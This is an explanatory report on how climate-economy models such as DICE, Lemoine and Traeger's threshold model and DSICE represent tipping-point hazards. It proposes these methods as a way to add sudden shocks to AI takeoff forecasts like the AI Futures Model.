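# Climate tipping-point models as analogues for shocks in AI takeoff forecasts

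## Hazard rates, climate-economy models and AI takeoff models

Climate-economy models compute how economic growth warms the planet and how that warming then harms the economy. Some include a climate tipping point, meaning that in any year the climate may shift permanently into a worse state, with a probability that depends on how much the planet has warmed. AI takeoff models, which are newer, are quantitative models of how fast artificial intelligence goes from its present abilities to far greater ones. They usually produce a smooth curve of progress, which does not account for events that could disrupt it, such as a war or the loss of a chip supplier. The climate models offer a method for including such events in a forecast, but it is less clear how much of that method still works when the thing at risk is a stock of chips and laboratories rather than an ice sheet.

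*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, a current example of a takeoff model, which produces dates for a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. Next is an AI that can take over all AI software research, and last is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The inputs are computing power, human labour, the degree to which AI already automates coding, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Increasing these inputs leads to better algorithms. Effective compute, a common measure of progress in such models, is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better AI then speeds up the research, and the cycle repeats. In the simulations, the last stage ranges from a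 takeoff of a few months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power arrives. Davidson's earlier *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measured takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and guessed that full human-level AI would need 10,000 times more effective compute than that.

Forecasters deal with uncertainty in these models mainly by varying the parameters, of which the AI Futures Model has 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses eight parameters and notes that changing a single parameter of the larger model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. New evidence also shifts the dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one forecaster's median for the automated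 coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. But even a wide range of smooth paths does not represent a sudden shock, such as the loss of half the chips in the third year.

Environmental economists began to model breaks of this kind in the 1970s. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, studied unforeseen events that cut a society's consumption to zero. Some were temporary, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, and others were permanent, such as running out of a resource that has no substitute. Economists who wrote about global warming in the following two decades applied the approach to climate.

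### Hazard and survival

The basic tool is the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the probability of getting through n years without the event, called the survival probability, is 0.99^n. It is 0.904 after 10 years and 0.366 after 100, so the probability that the event has happened rises from 9.6% to 63%. This is less than a tenfold increase because each year's 1% applies only if the event has not happened yet. The average wait for the event is 100 years, which is one divided by the hazard rate.

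Many models treat time as continuous. The survival probability up to time t is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds),

where h(s) is the hazard rate at time s. In words: add up the hazard over the whole period, and raise the number e to minus that total. The formula also covers a hazard that changes. Take a rate of 0.5% a year for fifty years and 1.5% a year for the next fifty. The total is the same as for a constant 1%, so the probability of the event within the century is again 63%. The timing differs, though. Halfway through, the rising hazard has produced the event with a probability of 22%, the constant one with 39%. Anyone who quotes only a probability "by 2100" leaves out this difference.

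The effect of a hazard also depends on the length of the forecast. Over five years, a hazard of 1% a year gives a 4.9% chance of a shock, and a hazard of 5% a year gives a 23% chance. The first would hardly move a takeoff forecast unless the damage were enormous. Models with monthly time steps need monthly rates, and dividing a large annual probability by twelve gives a rate that is too low. An event with a 50% chance of happening within a year has a monthly hazard of 5.6%, not 4.2%.

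In the climate models most relevant here, the hazard is state-dependent, meaning that it changes with a variable inside the model, usually temperature or the amount of carbon in the air. People's actions can therefore raise or lower it.

### Tipping points, regime shifts and absorbing states

A houseplant can illustrate three more terms. If it goes without water for a week, it wilts, but it recovers when watered. If it stays dry for much longer, so many roots die that water no longer helps. The degree of dryness at which this happens is a tipping point, a point past which a system moves into a different state and does not return when the cause is reversed. The plant then also responds differently to water, which used to make it grow and now makes it rot. Such a lasting change in the rules by which a system evolves is a regime shift. Cutting off a branch makes the plant smaller for a while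 but does not change how it grows, and in time it replaces what it lost. Death is an absorbing state, one that a model can enter but never leave.

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) uses "tipping point" in this strict sense. Its examples are melted ice sheets, large releases of methane and disrupted forests, none of which cooler weather would undo "over policy-relevant timescales". An ice sheet might regrow over many thousands of years, but its loss is effectively permanent in a model that ends in a few centuries. Similarly, an economist would treat the loss of a chip factory that takes four years to rebuild as temporary, but in a five-year AI forecast it is close to permanent.

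Other authors use "tipping point" more loosely. *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point* (Muttoni, 2023) simulates four scenarios, including an environmental catastrophe that destroys part of the world's capital but brings no long-term change. That is a one-time loss (a "lopped branch" in this report's terms), not a regime shift.

### DICE and the social cost of carbon

Most of the tipping models discussed below start from DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus developed around 1990. DICE is an integrated assessment model (IAM), a model that joins an economy to a physical or technical system so that each affects the other. The term has since spread to AI, where *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model of automation. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest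 version of DICE. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output. Production releases carbon dioxide, part of which stays in the air and warms the planet after a delay, and warming destroys a share of output. In every period, a hypothetical social planner divides output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The planner tries to maximise total human well-being over time, giving less weight to later well-being (discounting). Under the policies of 2023, the model projects that in 2100 the world will be 3.6 °C warmer than before industrialisation and will lose 4.4% of its output to climate damage. Under the planner's best policy, these figures are 2.6 °C and 2.3%.

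How DICE treats tipping depends on its damage function, the equation that turns temperature into lost output. The loss is proportional to the square of warming, so it is 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. This curve is smooth, with no temperature at which damage suddenly jumps. It is also reversible, because the loss in any year depends only on that year's temperature. If the planet warmed to 3 °C and then cooled to 1.5 °C, the yearly loss would fall from 3.1% to about 0.8%. Barrage and Nordhaus allow for tipping points with an extra loss of 1% of output at 3 °C, but this follows the same curve and would shrink in the same way. They acknowledge that the curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damages. Lemoine and Traeger had made the general complaint in 2012 that models for pricing carbon emissions allowed only "smooth and reversible changes" in the climate.

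The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the money value of the harm done by one more ton of emissions. To estimate it, a modeller in effect adds one ton to a given year's emissions, follows the extra warming through the model, and adds up the consumption lost in all later years, discounted to the present. For 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus arrive at $66 per ton of carbon dioxide under existing policies and $50 under the planner's best policy, where there is less damage for an extra ton to add to. The discount rate matters far more than this difference in policy, with an SCC of $32 at 5% a year and $485 at 1%. In a model with a tipping point, an extra ton also makes the tipping event more likely, which gives the planner a further reason to put a high price on it. Modellers therefore usually measure how much a tipping risk should change policy by how much it raises the SCC.

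Some authors price a ton of carbon dioxide and others a ton of carbon. Carbon accounts for 12 of the 44 units of mass in a carbon dioxide molecule, so burning one ton of carbon produces 44/12 = 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. A price per ton of carbon is therefore 3.67 times the equivalent price per ton of carbon dioxide, and the $66 above equals $242 per ton of carbon. Converting a quantity of carbon to carbon dioxide means multiplying by 3.67, so 10 billion tons of carbon are 36.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide.

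### Risks that policy can change and risks that it cannot

Economists call a hazard exogenous when its probability comes from outside the model and endogenous when decisions inside the model can change it. For a homeowner, the chance of an earthquake is exogenous, while the chance of a kitchen fire is endogenous because it depends partly on how the owner cooks. Stronger walls, savings or insurance can reduce the harm from an earthquake but not its likelihood. Lemoine and Traeger call reducing the harm from an event self-insurance and reducing its likelihood self-protection. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) observed that most economic models of uncertainty treated probabilities as acts of nature, whereas the risks of climate change become endogenous once societies act to reduce them.

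The distinction can reverse the policy that a model recommends. The clearest demonstration comes from Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1998), in *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe*, which appeared as a journal article in 1999. By their own account it was the first attempt to put a hazard rate into a numerical integrated assessment model of global warming. Their planner maximises

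∫ [S(t)·U(t) + (1 − S(t))·V(t)] e^(−rt) dt,

where U is well-being if the catastrophe has not happened by time t, V is well-being if it has, S is the survival probability and r is the discount rate. In one scenario the hazard is a constant 1% a year and V is zero, so the catastrophe wipes out all well-being for good. The survival probability is then e^(−0.01t), and multiplying it by the discount factor e^(−0.03t) gives e^(−0.04t). A planner with a 3% discount rate who faces this risk behaves exactly like one with a 4% discount rate who faces no risk at all. The future counts for less because it may never come. By 2090 the catastrophe has happened with a probability of 63%, and yet the planner cuts emissions less than in a world without catastrophes.

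In the other catastrophe scenarios, the hazard rises from zero at the 1990 temperature, in proportion to the warming since then raised to the power 1.5. Gjerde and colleagues set its scale so that uncontrolled emissions would have a 4.8% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2090, which averages at most slightly more than 0.05% a year. Although this risk is much smaller, it leads to much stricter policy. Without any catastrophe, the planner lets the world emit about 6 billion tons of carbon in 2100. If a catastrophe would reduce well-being to zero, emissions fall to 1 billion tons by 2085. With gradual climate damage removed from the model, the risk of catastrophe still justified deeper cuts than gradual damage did on its own.

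The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The 4.8% is the average answer in a survey of experts by Nordhaus, in which natural scientists averaged 12% and economists outside the environmental field 0.4%, and the best emissions path changes a good deal between those values. The survey also asked about a loss of more than a quarter of world output, which is far milder than the loss of all well-being. The constant hazard weakens climate policy so neatly only because nothing of value remains after the event. If people survive but are poorer, the planner has a reason to save more beforehand as self-insurance. In any model, a constant hazard removes one motive for restraint, because cutting back the activity would not make the event less likely. Another motive can remain. Lemoine and Traeger show that if an extra ton of emissions does more harm after the tipping point than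 before it, the prospect of tipping raises the expected harm from emissions even when the planner cannot change the probability of tipping.

An endogenous hazard can take more than one form. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, let the risk of an irreversible collapse depend on the concentration of pollution, and assumed that more pollution never lowers it. Because the collapse is random, the risk recurs every year if pollution stays high but steady, and over a long enough time the collapse becomes almost certain. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assumed instead that the event occurs when pollution reaches a fixed but unknown level. Any level that the world has already reached without harm must then be safe, so a planner who holds pollution steady faces no further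 risk. They found a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to emit only as much as nature removes.

Papers differ in which kinds of uncertainty they call endogenous. Tsur and Zemel call their own endogenous and Clarke and Reed's exogenous, because in Clarke and Reed's model the probability depends only on the current level of pollution, not on its history. Here, both hazards count as endogenous because policy can change them.

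Gjerde and colleagues favored treating climate catastrophe as a risk that recurs every year rather than as the crossing of an unknown trigger. They argued that it depends on many interacting causes besides average temperature, and that its consequences arrive after long lags. These lags seriously weaken the assumption that temperatures already reached are safe, because people may not notice for decades that the trigger has been crossed. Both approaches have still been used in DICE, with Lemoine and Traeger adding the unknown trigger and the DSICE model adding the yearly risk.

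## A temperature threshold at an unknown location: Lemoine and Traeger's version of DICE

Lemoine and Traeger's model is the 2007 version of DICE with one addition, a possible threshold somewhere above the present temperature. If the planet warms past it, the climate permanently follows different equations. The planner knows what the new equations would be but not where the threshold lies. Lemoine and Traeger's 2012 working paper sets out the model in full. Its main results appeared in *Watch Your Step* (2014), and its material on distrust of probabilities became a separate article, *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016).

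Each simulation contains one of two tipping points. The feedback tipping point makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide. DICE assumes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, and tipping raises this to 4, 5 or 6 °C. Thawing permafrost could have this effect by releasing methane, and so could shrinking ice sheets, because bare ground reflects less sunlight than ice. The sink tipping point weakens the oceans, soils and forests that absorb carbon dioxide. They then remove 25%, 50% or 75% less of it from the air, so each ton warms the planet for longer.

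Both are regime shifts. Lemoine and Traeger call them extreme cases and write that there is no clear guidance from climate science on how to model a particular tipping point. They also assume that the change is complete in the year the threshold is crossed, an assumption not made in DSICE.

### Working backwards from the world after tipping

How bad tipping would be depends on how well a planner could cope afterwards. Lemoine and Traeger therefore solve the world after tipping first. They use Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation as the well-being that the best choice brings this year, plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to next year. For the world after tipping, the equation is

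V₁(s) = max over x of { u(x, s) + β·E[V₁(s′)] }, where s′ = g₁(x, ε, s).

Here s is the present situation, made up of the capital stock, the carbon dioxide in the air, the temperature and the date. The planner's choices are x, this year's well-being is u, and β is the discount factor. The function g₁ turns this year's situation into next year's, s′, under the rules of the tipped world. A random shock ε makes some years hotter than others, and E averages over these shocks. The planner makes the best choices available in the damaged climate, knowing that the damage is permanent.

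The equation does not mention the world before tipping, because there is no way back to it. Once V₁ is available, it goes into the equation for the world before tipping:

V₀(s) = max over x of { u(x, s) + β·E[(1 − h)·V₀(s′) + h·V₁(s′)] }, where s′ = g₀(x, ε, s).

The rules g₀ are those of ordinary DICE, and h is the hazard, the probability of crossing the threshold between this year and the next. The planner chooses knowing that the world will tip by next year with probability h. If next year is worth 100 units of well-being without tipping and 80 with it, a 3% hazard gives it an expected value of 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 80 = 99.4.

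In earlier models, such as that of Gjerde and colleagues, the modeller chose in advance the level of well-being after a catastrophe. Lemoine and Traeger's model calculates it, and the loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, depends on the conditions when tipping happens. Crossing the feedback tipping point causes a relatively small loss while the air still holds little carbon dioxide, because the planner can respond by cutting emissions sharply. The loss is larger at a high concentration, because no cut can quickly remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

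Neither equation can be solved exactly, so a computer starts with a guess at the value of every situation, finds the best choices under that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats this until the values settle. The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of variables that describe the situation, which limits how detailed the model's climate can be. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2010), an early version, used one fewer variable by computing temperature directly from carbon dioxide. This removes the delay in warming, which matters a good deal for the best policy.

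### The threshold-crossing hazard

The planner has no reason to think one temperature a likelier threshold than another nearby. Lemoine and Traeger therefore use a uniform prior: every temperature between the highest reached so far and some upper bound has the same chance of being the threshold. With T for the present temperature, T′ for next year's and T̄ for the upper bound, the hazard is

h = max{0, (min(T′, T̄) − T) / (T̄ − T)}.

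The numerator is the range of new temperatures that the planet reaches this year, and the denominator is the whole range that it had not reached before this year. The "min" keeps the hazard from exceeding 100%, and the "max" sets it to zero when the planet cools.

If the upper bound is 7.8 °C, warming from 1.0 to 1.2 °C covers 0.2 of the remaining 6.8 degrees, so the risk of crossing the threshold is 2.9%. The same step from 3.0 °C covers 0.2 of the remaining 4.8 degrees, so the risk is 4.2%. If the planet stops warming, the risk is zero, whether at 1 °C or 5 °C. This is a threshold-crossing hazard, which arises only when a variable enters values it has never reached before.

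The upper bound of 7.8 °C comes from *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), a draft that extends the model to three tipping points. They chose it so that the lowest of the three thresholds would lie at 2.5 °C on average. The working paper has a single threshold, and the upper bound has to be only 4.27 °C to put that threshold at 2.5 °C on average, because 4.27 °C is as far above 2.5 °C as the 0.73 °C of warming in 2005 was below it. With this smaller upper bound, the two steps in the example carry risks of 6.1% and 15.7%. The reasons for choosing 2.5 °C are fairly loose. It roughly fits the political goal of limiting warming to 2 °C and an expert assessment of when large, abrupt changes become a significant risk.

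The yearly risks add up to a total that depends only on how far the temperature rises. With the bound at 7.8 °C, warming from 1.0 to 3.0 °C carries a total risk of 2.0/6.8, or 29%, whether it takes twenty years or two hundred. Slower warming only postpones the event, though that still has value to a planner who discounts the future. Under a recurring risk like Clarke and Reed's, by contrast, a century at 3 °C would be far more dangerous than a decade.

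The formula compares next year's temperature with the present one. This works because the temperature in DICE rises to a single peak and then falls. For a variable that goes up and down repeatedly, T would have to be the highest value so far, or the model would count every recovery from a dip as a new risk. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar problem for a natural resource that collapses if its stock falls below an unknown level. The planner must track both the current stock and the lowest stock so far. While the stock is above its record low, there is no immediate risk of collapse and the planner learns nothing new about the threshold.

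Décamps and colleagues also let random shocks move the stock, so bad luck alone can push it to a new low. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, an unusually hot year does more damage to the economy but can't trigger the tipping point, because only the underlying temperature, without the yearly shocks, can cross the threshold.

### Learning by survival

If warming reaches 3 °C without triggering the tipping point, the planner learns that the threshold is not below 3 °C. The planner then shifts the probability once assigned to lower temperatures onto the higher ones that remain, which is why the 0.2-degree step carries more risk at 3.0 °C than at 1.0 °C.

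The growing danger comes partly from the prior. If the threshold must lie below 4.27 °C, a planner who has reached 4.2 °C without crossing it must expect to cross it within the next 0.07 °C of warming. An exponential prior, which has no upper bound, would give every further 0.2 °C the same risk, however warm the planet already was. The uniform prior also allows for the possibility that no tipping point exists. Without any tipping risk, the planner would let warming peak at 3.33 °C, so warming would never cross a threshold between 3.33 °C and 4.27 °C. This range holds 27% of the probability in 2005, and Lemoine and Traeger note that this can be treated as the chance that there is no threshold.

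Learning by survival also assumes that the planner notices a crossing at once. That is doubtful for a slowly melting ice sheet, given the long lags that Gjerde and colleagues describe. Tankov (2025) models a planner who detects tipping only through noisy measurements. The best policy then alternates between strict and lax periods, rather than changing smoothly, as the perceived likelihood of having tipped changes. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, compares a planner who sees a crossing immediately with one who never finds out during the simulation. As long as no tipping has occurred, the first planner sets a lower tax, because the second has to allow for the possibility that it already has.

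### The marginal hazard effect and the differential welfare impact

The planner's best carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon. In a model without tipping, this is the amount by which one more ton of emissions reduces V₀. The risk of tipping adds two terms:

marginal hazard effect = (rise in h caused by the ton) × (V₀ − V₁),

differential welfare impact = h × (harm from the ton after tipping − harm from the ton before tipping).

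If the hazard were exogenous, the marginal hazard effect would be zero, but the differential welfare impact would remain.

Suppose, for illustration, that tipping would cost $20 trillion and that an extra billion tons of carbon dioxide raises next year's hazard by 0.01 percentage points. Those tons then have an expected cost of $2 billion, so the marginal hazard effect adds $2 to the price of each ton. Suppose also that the hazard is 1% and that a ton does $25 of harm after tipping but $10 before it. The differential welfare impact is then 1% of $15, or 15 cents. It is small because the $15 difference is multiplied by the hazard, whereas the marginal hazard effect depends on the change in the hazard rather than its level.

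Outside climate policy, the differential welfare impact can oppose the marginal hazard effect. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country. More borrowing raises the chance that investors lose confidence and demand much higher interest, and this marginal hazard effect is a reason to borrow less. In 2011, however, European leaders arranged for Greece's creditors to give up part of what they were owed. Another country that expects the same relief would repay only part of its debt after a crisis, so the differential welfare impact is a reason for it to borrow more.

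In the climate simulations, the differential welfare impact is too small to show on a graph. Most of the rise in the tax comes from the effect of today's emissions on threshold crossings in later years, since carbon dioxide stays in the air and warms the planet with a delay. This effect is already part of V₀. The marginal hazard effect, which covers only the coming year, is the second-largest contributor.

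This division may explain a disagreement about how much the endogenous hazard matters. Lemoine and Traeger conclude in the working paper that tipping points often matter mainly because policy can change their probability, while Wiskich says the endogenous hazard contributes little to the published tax increase. The hazard's share is much lower if one counts only the current year's marginal hazard effect than if one also counts later crossings.

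### Why the planner does not stop at the edge of the safe range

The hazard falls to zero as soon as warming stops, so the marginal hazard effect does too. An extra ton of emissions carries a tipping risk only if it pushes the temperature to a new record. If the planner could set the temperature directly, the natural choice would be to hold it at the highest level that past experience has shown to be safe. When Lemoine and Traeger tested this by removing the warming delay from their model, the planner kept the temperature constant for most of the following century.

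With the delay, the plateau disappears. The temperature peaks only after the concentration of carbon dioxide has started to fall. To hold the temperature at its peak, the planner would have to let emissions rise again, which is usually not worthwhile when cutting them keeps getting cheaper.

Wiskich did find a long plateau and a rebound in emissions when the model included a delay. The difference probably comes from the severity of tipping. Tipping multiplies climate damage more than thirtyfold in Wiskich's model, while Wiskich calculates that the strongest feedback tipping point in Lemoine and Traeger's model multiplies damage by four.

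The delay also determines which policies can reduce the immediate risk. Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh (2015), in *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering*, add a second policy, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, to a model of the same type. In their theoretical version, reflecting sunlight lowers the next period's temperature, while cutting emissions takes one period longer to have an effect. The marginal hazard effect therefore appears in the equation for reflecting sunlight but drops out of the one for cutting emissions. Emissions cuts can still reduce the risk of tipping later.

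### Results for stronger warming and weaker carbon sinks

The working paper's main simulations use the upper bound of 4.27 °C and follow a case in which tipping happens never to occur, to show how a planner behaves while it remains possible. The last column below, calculated from the hazard formula, gives the probability, as of 2005, that a threshold lies between the warming in that year and peak warming.

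| Tipping point the planner fears | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of tipping on the way to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 °C | 637 | 73%, if a threshold did exist |
| Feedback, sensitivity rises to 4 °C | 3.0 °C | 592 | 64% |
| Feedback, sensitivity rises to 6 °C | 2.8 °C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 3.2 °C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 3.0 °C | 588 | 64% |

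The largest fall in peak warming is 0.5 °C, a figure also given in the published article's abstract. Even then, the planner accepts a 58% chance of tipping. A major reason is that the planner doesn't know where the threshold is. In Lemoine and Traeger's early version, a planner who knows the threshold's location stays below it if it is at 2.5 °C or higher. When the location is unknown, no limit guarantees safety, and each tenth of a degree avoided removes only a little of the risk.

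The carbon tax for 2015 is close to $10 per ton of carbon dioxide without tipping risk, $13.50 with the strongest feedback tipping point, and $14 with the strongest sink tipping point. The increase is given as up to 45% in the working paper's abstract, but as about 40% in its introduction and conclusion, which matches the rounded dollar amounts. The figure in the early version was 50%. Wiskich reports a range of 25% to 40% for the published article. Lemoine and Traeger's published abstract gives no percentage, only that tipping risk raises the tax more strongly over time. The 45% is therefore best treated as the top of the working paper's range.

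Even an increase of $4 per ton is no larger than the effect of a technical choice about how often the planner can revise policy. The planner can do so once a decade in DICE and every year in Lemoine and Traeger's version. With no tipping point in the model, switching to yearly revisions lowers the social cost of carbon in 2015 by about $4.

The two tipping points have their greatest proportional effect on the tax at different times. The effect of the feedback tipping point peaks shortly after 2100, because this tipping point does more harm as carbon dioxide accumulates. The effect of the sink tipping point peaks shortly after 2050. Weaker sinks are harmful even when the concentration is low, because land and oceans may for a while release more carbon dioxide than they absorb, whatever the planner does about emissions. These patterns arise because tipping changes the climate's equations. A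 model that only subtracted a fixed amount of well-being after tipping would not produce them.

In another experiment, the planner knows nothing of any threshold until the climate tips in 2075. After a feedback tipping point, the planner raises the carbon tax so much that the carbon dioxide concentration ends up lower than it would have been without tipping. After a sink tipping point, the planner raises the tax less, the concentration rises much more, and warming eventually peaks at a higher level than after a feedback tipping point.

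It is less certain how a planner who anticipated the danger would respond. Heutel and colleagues replicated Lemoine and Traeger's results to check their solution method. But in their simulations of the feedback tipping point without geoengineering, an early crossing lowers the carbon price because there is no longer a threshold to avoid. Each ton also does more harm after tipping, which pushes the price up, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the details of the model.

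### Distrust of the probabilities

Nobody can observe how often planets tip, so the uniform prior is a guess, and Lemoine and Traeger say as much. Many people dislike such guesses more than they dislike risks with well-measured odds. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. To include it, Lemoine and Traeger replace the average of V₀ and V₁ in the second Bellman equation with

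f⁻¹[(1 − h)·f(V₀) + h·f(V₁)],

where f is a curve that flattens out as value rises, so that the bad outcome weighs more heavily. If f is a straight line, the ordinary average returns. The extra aversion applies only to tipping. The planner treats yearly temperature shocks as an ordinary risk, because there are records from which to estimate them.

Ambiguity aversion has two opposite effects on the tax. It usually reduces the differential welfare impact, which lowers the tax. It also makes the planner willing to pay more to avoid a small chance of tipping, which strengthens the marginal hazard effect and raises the tax. The second effect is larger because the yearly hazard is small, so the tax rises overall. If the hazard were large, ambiguity aversion could instead weaken the marginal hazard effect, because a planner who expects tipping anyway may prefer to save resources for afterwards.

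Aversion to tipping uncertainty has a modest net effect in the simulations. Lemoine and Traeger raise the planner's aversion from 2, the value DICE uses for ordinary risk, to an extreme 100. For the medium version of either tipping point, this raises the tax in 2015 by 6%. By 2050 the increase is 12% for the feedback tipping point and 7% for the sinks. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2 °C. Lemoine and Traeger (2016) also describe the increase in the tax as small. Titton (2026) has since examined a related question, the economic cost of being unable to assign probabilities to tipping points.

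The choice of prior makes a larger difference. Lowering its upper bound from 4.27 to 3 °C raises the 2015 tax to $16.50 for the strong tipping points, and warming peaks just above 2.5 °C. As the bound rises towards 9 °C, the best policy approaches that of a world without tipping points, because the same total probability is spread over a wider range and each degree of warming adds less risk of crossing the threshold. A planner who is less certain where the threshold lies, because it could be at much higher temperatures, therefore does less to avoid it.

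## A yearly risk that rises with temperature: DSICE

The economists Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek built DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy) from the 2007 version of DICE, which is also the starting point for Lemoine and Traeger's model. In DSICE, unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model, the yearly probability of tipping depends on how warm the planet is, whether or not it is still warming. A planet that stays at 3 °C therefore faces the same risk every year. Clarke and Reed had assumed this kind of level-dependent hazard for pollution.

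The planner in DSICE revises policy every year and looks 600 years ahead. Nine state variables describe the situation at the start of each year: the capital stock; the carbon in the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean; the temperatures of the air and the ocean; the stage of the tipping process; the level of productivity; and the current tendency of productivity to grow faster or slower than its trend. Lemoine and Traeger used only capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and the date. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, object that no smaller system can fully reproduce DICE's climate, because all its parts interact. The extra detail adds computing time. The largest case in Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, consisted of 366 billion small optimisation problems and took almost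 eight hours on 110,688 processor cores.

A simpler version of the model shows most clearly how the tipping risk works. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, left out the random changes in productivity and studied only how a possible tipping point affects the best carbon tax.

### The hazard and the three phases

The tipping process is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and not on the path that led there. The probability of getting through a year without tipping is

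P(no tipping) = exp(−λ · max{0, T − T_b}),

where T is the warming of the air since 1900, T_b is a baseline of 1 °C, and λ sets how fast the risk rises with temperature. The default λ is 0.0025 per °C per year. At 2 °C above the 1900 level the planet is 1 °C above the baseline, so the risk is 0.25% a year. At 3 °C it is 0.5%, and below 1 °C it is zero. Lontzek and colleagues describe T − T_b more loosely as the warming since 2000, when the planet was already some 0.7 °C warmer than in 1900.

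Tipping does no damage until it is triggered, which happens after a random number of years. The trigger starts an irreversible transition, during which the damage grows by the same amount every year. The time from the trigger to the full damage is called the transition time. By default, it is 50 years and the full damage is 10% of world output, so the loss grows by 0.2 percentage points a year. The system then enters an absorbing state, in which the full loss continues permanently.

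If J is the share of output that tipping has destroyed so far, the share that remains after all climate damage is

(1 − J) / (1 + 0.0028·T²).

The denominator is the ordinary damage curve from the 2007 version of DICE, which reduces output by 2.5% at 3 °C. If a tipping event has also run its full course, the total loss is 12.2%. If the planet then cooled to 1.5 °C, the ordinary damage would fall to 0.6%, but the total loss would still be 10.6%.

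Tipping in DSICE therefore permanently lowers the level of economic output. The economy can keep growing from that lower level, and the climate follows the same equations as before. The planner therefore has no reason to cut emissions more after tipping than before, unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model, where a stronger warming feedback provides one. Once tipping has begun in DSICE, no policy can stop or slow it, so the part of the carbon tax that was meant to delay it no longer serves a purpose.

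### From a survey of experts to a hazard rate

Nobody has records from which to estimate λ, so it comes from opinion. In 2009, Kriegler and colleagues published a survey of 52 climate scientists, who had given ranges of probability that various parts of the climate would tip by 2200 under three ranges of future temperature. Five candidates drew enough answers to use: a shift in the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the loss of Greenland's ice sheet, a collapse of the one in West Antarctica, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and stronger El Niño swings in the Pacific. The single tipping event in this version of DSICE can stand for any of them. (A later version gives each of the five its own hazard.)

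The survey answers are cumulative probabilities, but the model uses a yearly rate. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues explain the conversion in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, the manuscript of the 2015 article. They used the middle temperature range, in which the planet is 2 to 4 °C warmer in 2200 than in 2000. The scientists' probabilities that at least one of the five would tip ranged from 37% to 100%. Lontzek and colleagues lowered the upper end to 90.55%, because no finite hazard can produce a probability of 100%, and matched the midpoint, 63.78%, to a path that warms by about 3 °C. By the survival formula, a cumulative probability of 63.78% requires a total hazard of 1.016. At a λ of 0.0025, that is about 400 degree-years above the baseline, such as two centuries at an average of 2 °C.

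Repeating the exercise for the cooler and hotter ranges gave average values of about 0.003 and 0.0025. Lontzek and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the experts' beliefs are consistent and that a straight-line relation between temperature and risk fits them well. The similarity is a fair check on the shape of the formula, but it gives much less assurance about the level of risk, on which the experts disagreed widely. For the coolest range, λ runs from 0.001 for a representative optimist to 0.0053 for a pessimist. Weighting the scientists by their expertise would have lowered the bottom of the middle range from 37% to 16%, but Lontzek and colleagues set that result aside. Cai and colleagues mention an even sharper split in a 2007 survey about the Atlantic circulation. Some experts thought it could not collapse by 2100 even with 6 °C of further warming, while a third put the probability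 above 60%.

The survey also doesn't settle whether tipping is better modelled as a yearly risk that depends on the temperature or as a threshold at an unknown temperature. If the temperature only ever rises, both can produce the same cumulative probabilities. Lontzek and colleagues accept this, and add that some of the experts may have had a threshold in mind. Modellers can therefore use the answers to set the size of the risk while the planet warms, but the answers are poor evidence about what happens to the risk when the warming stops.

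### A 50% higher carbon tax

With the default settings and the planner's best policy, the probability that tipping has begun is about 2.5% by 2050, 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. Although the damage comes even later, the tipping risk raises the best carbon tax in 2005 from $36.7 to $55.6 per ton of carbon, or from $10 to about $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. This 50% increase is somewhat larger than Lemoine and Traeger found for their strongest tipping points. Lontzek and colleagues advise readers to focus more on such relative changes than on the dollar amounts, because later versions of DICE produce higher taxes even without tipping.

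The extra tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. Across the other cases that Lontzek and colleagues computed, each additional dollar of tax per ton of carbon came with roughly one more year of delay.

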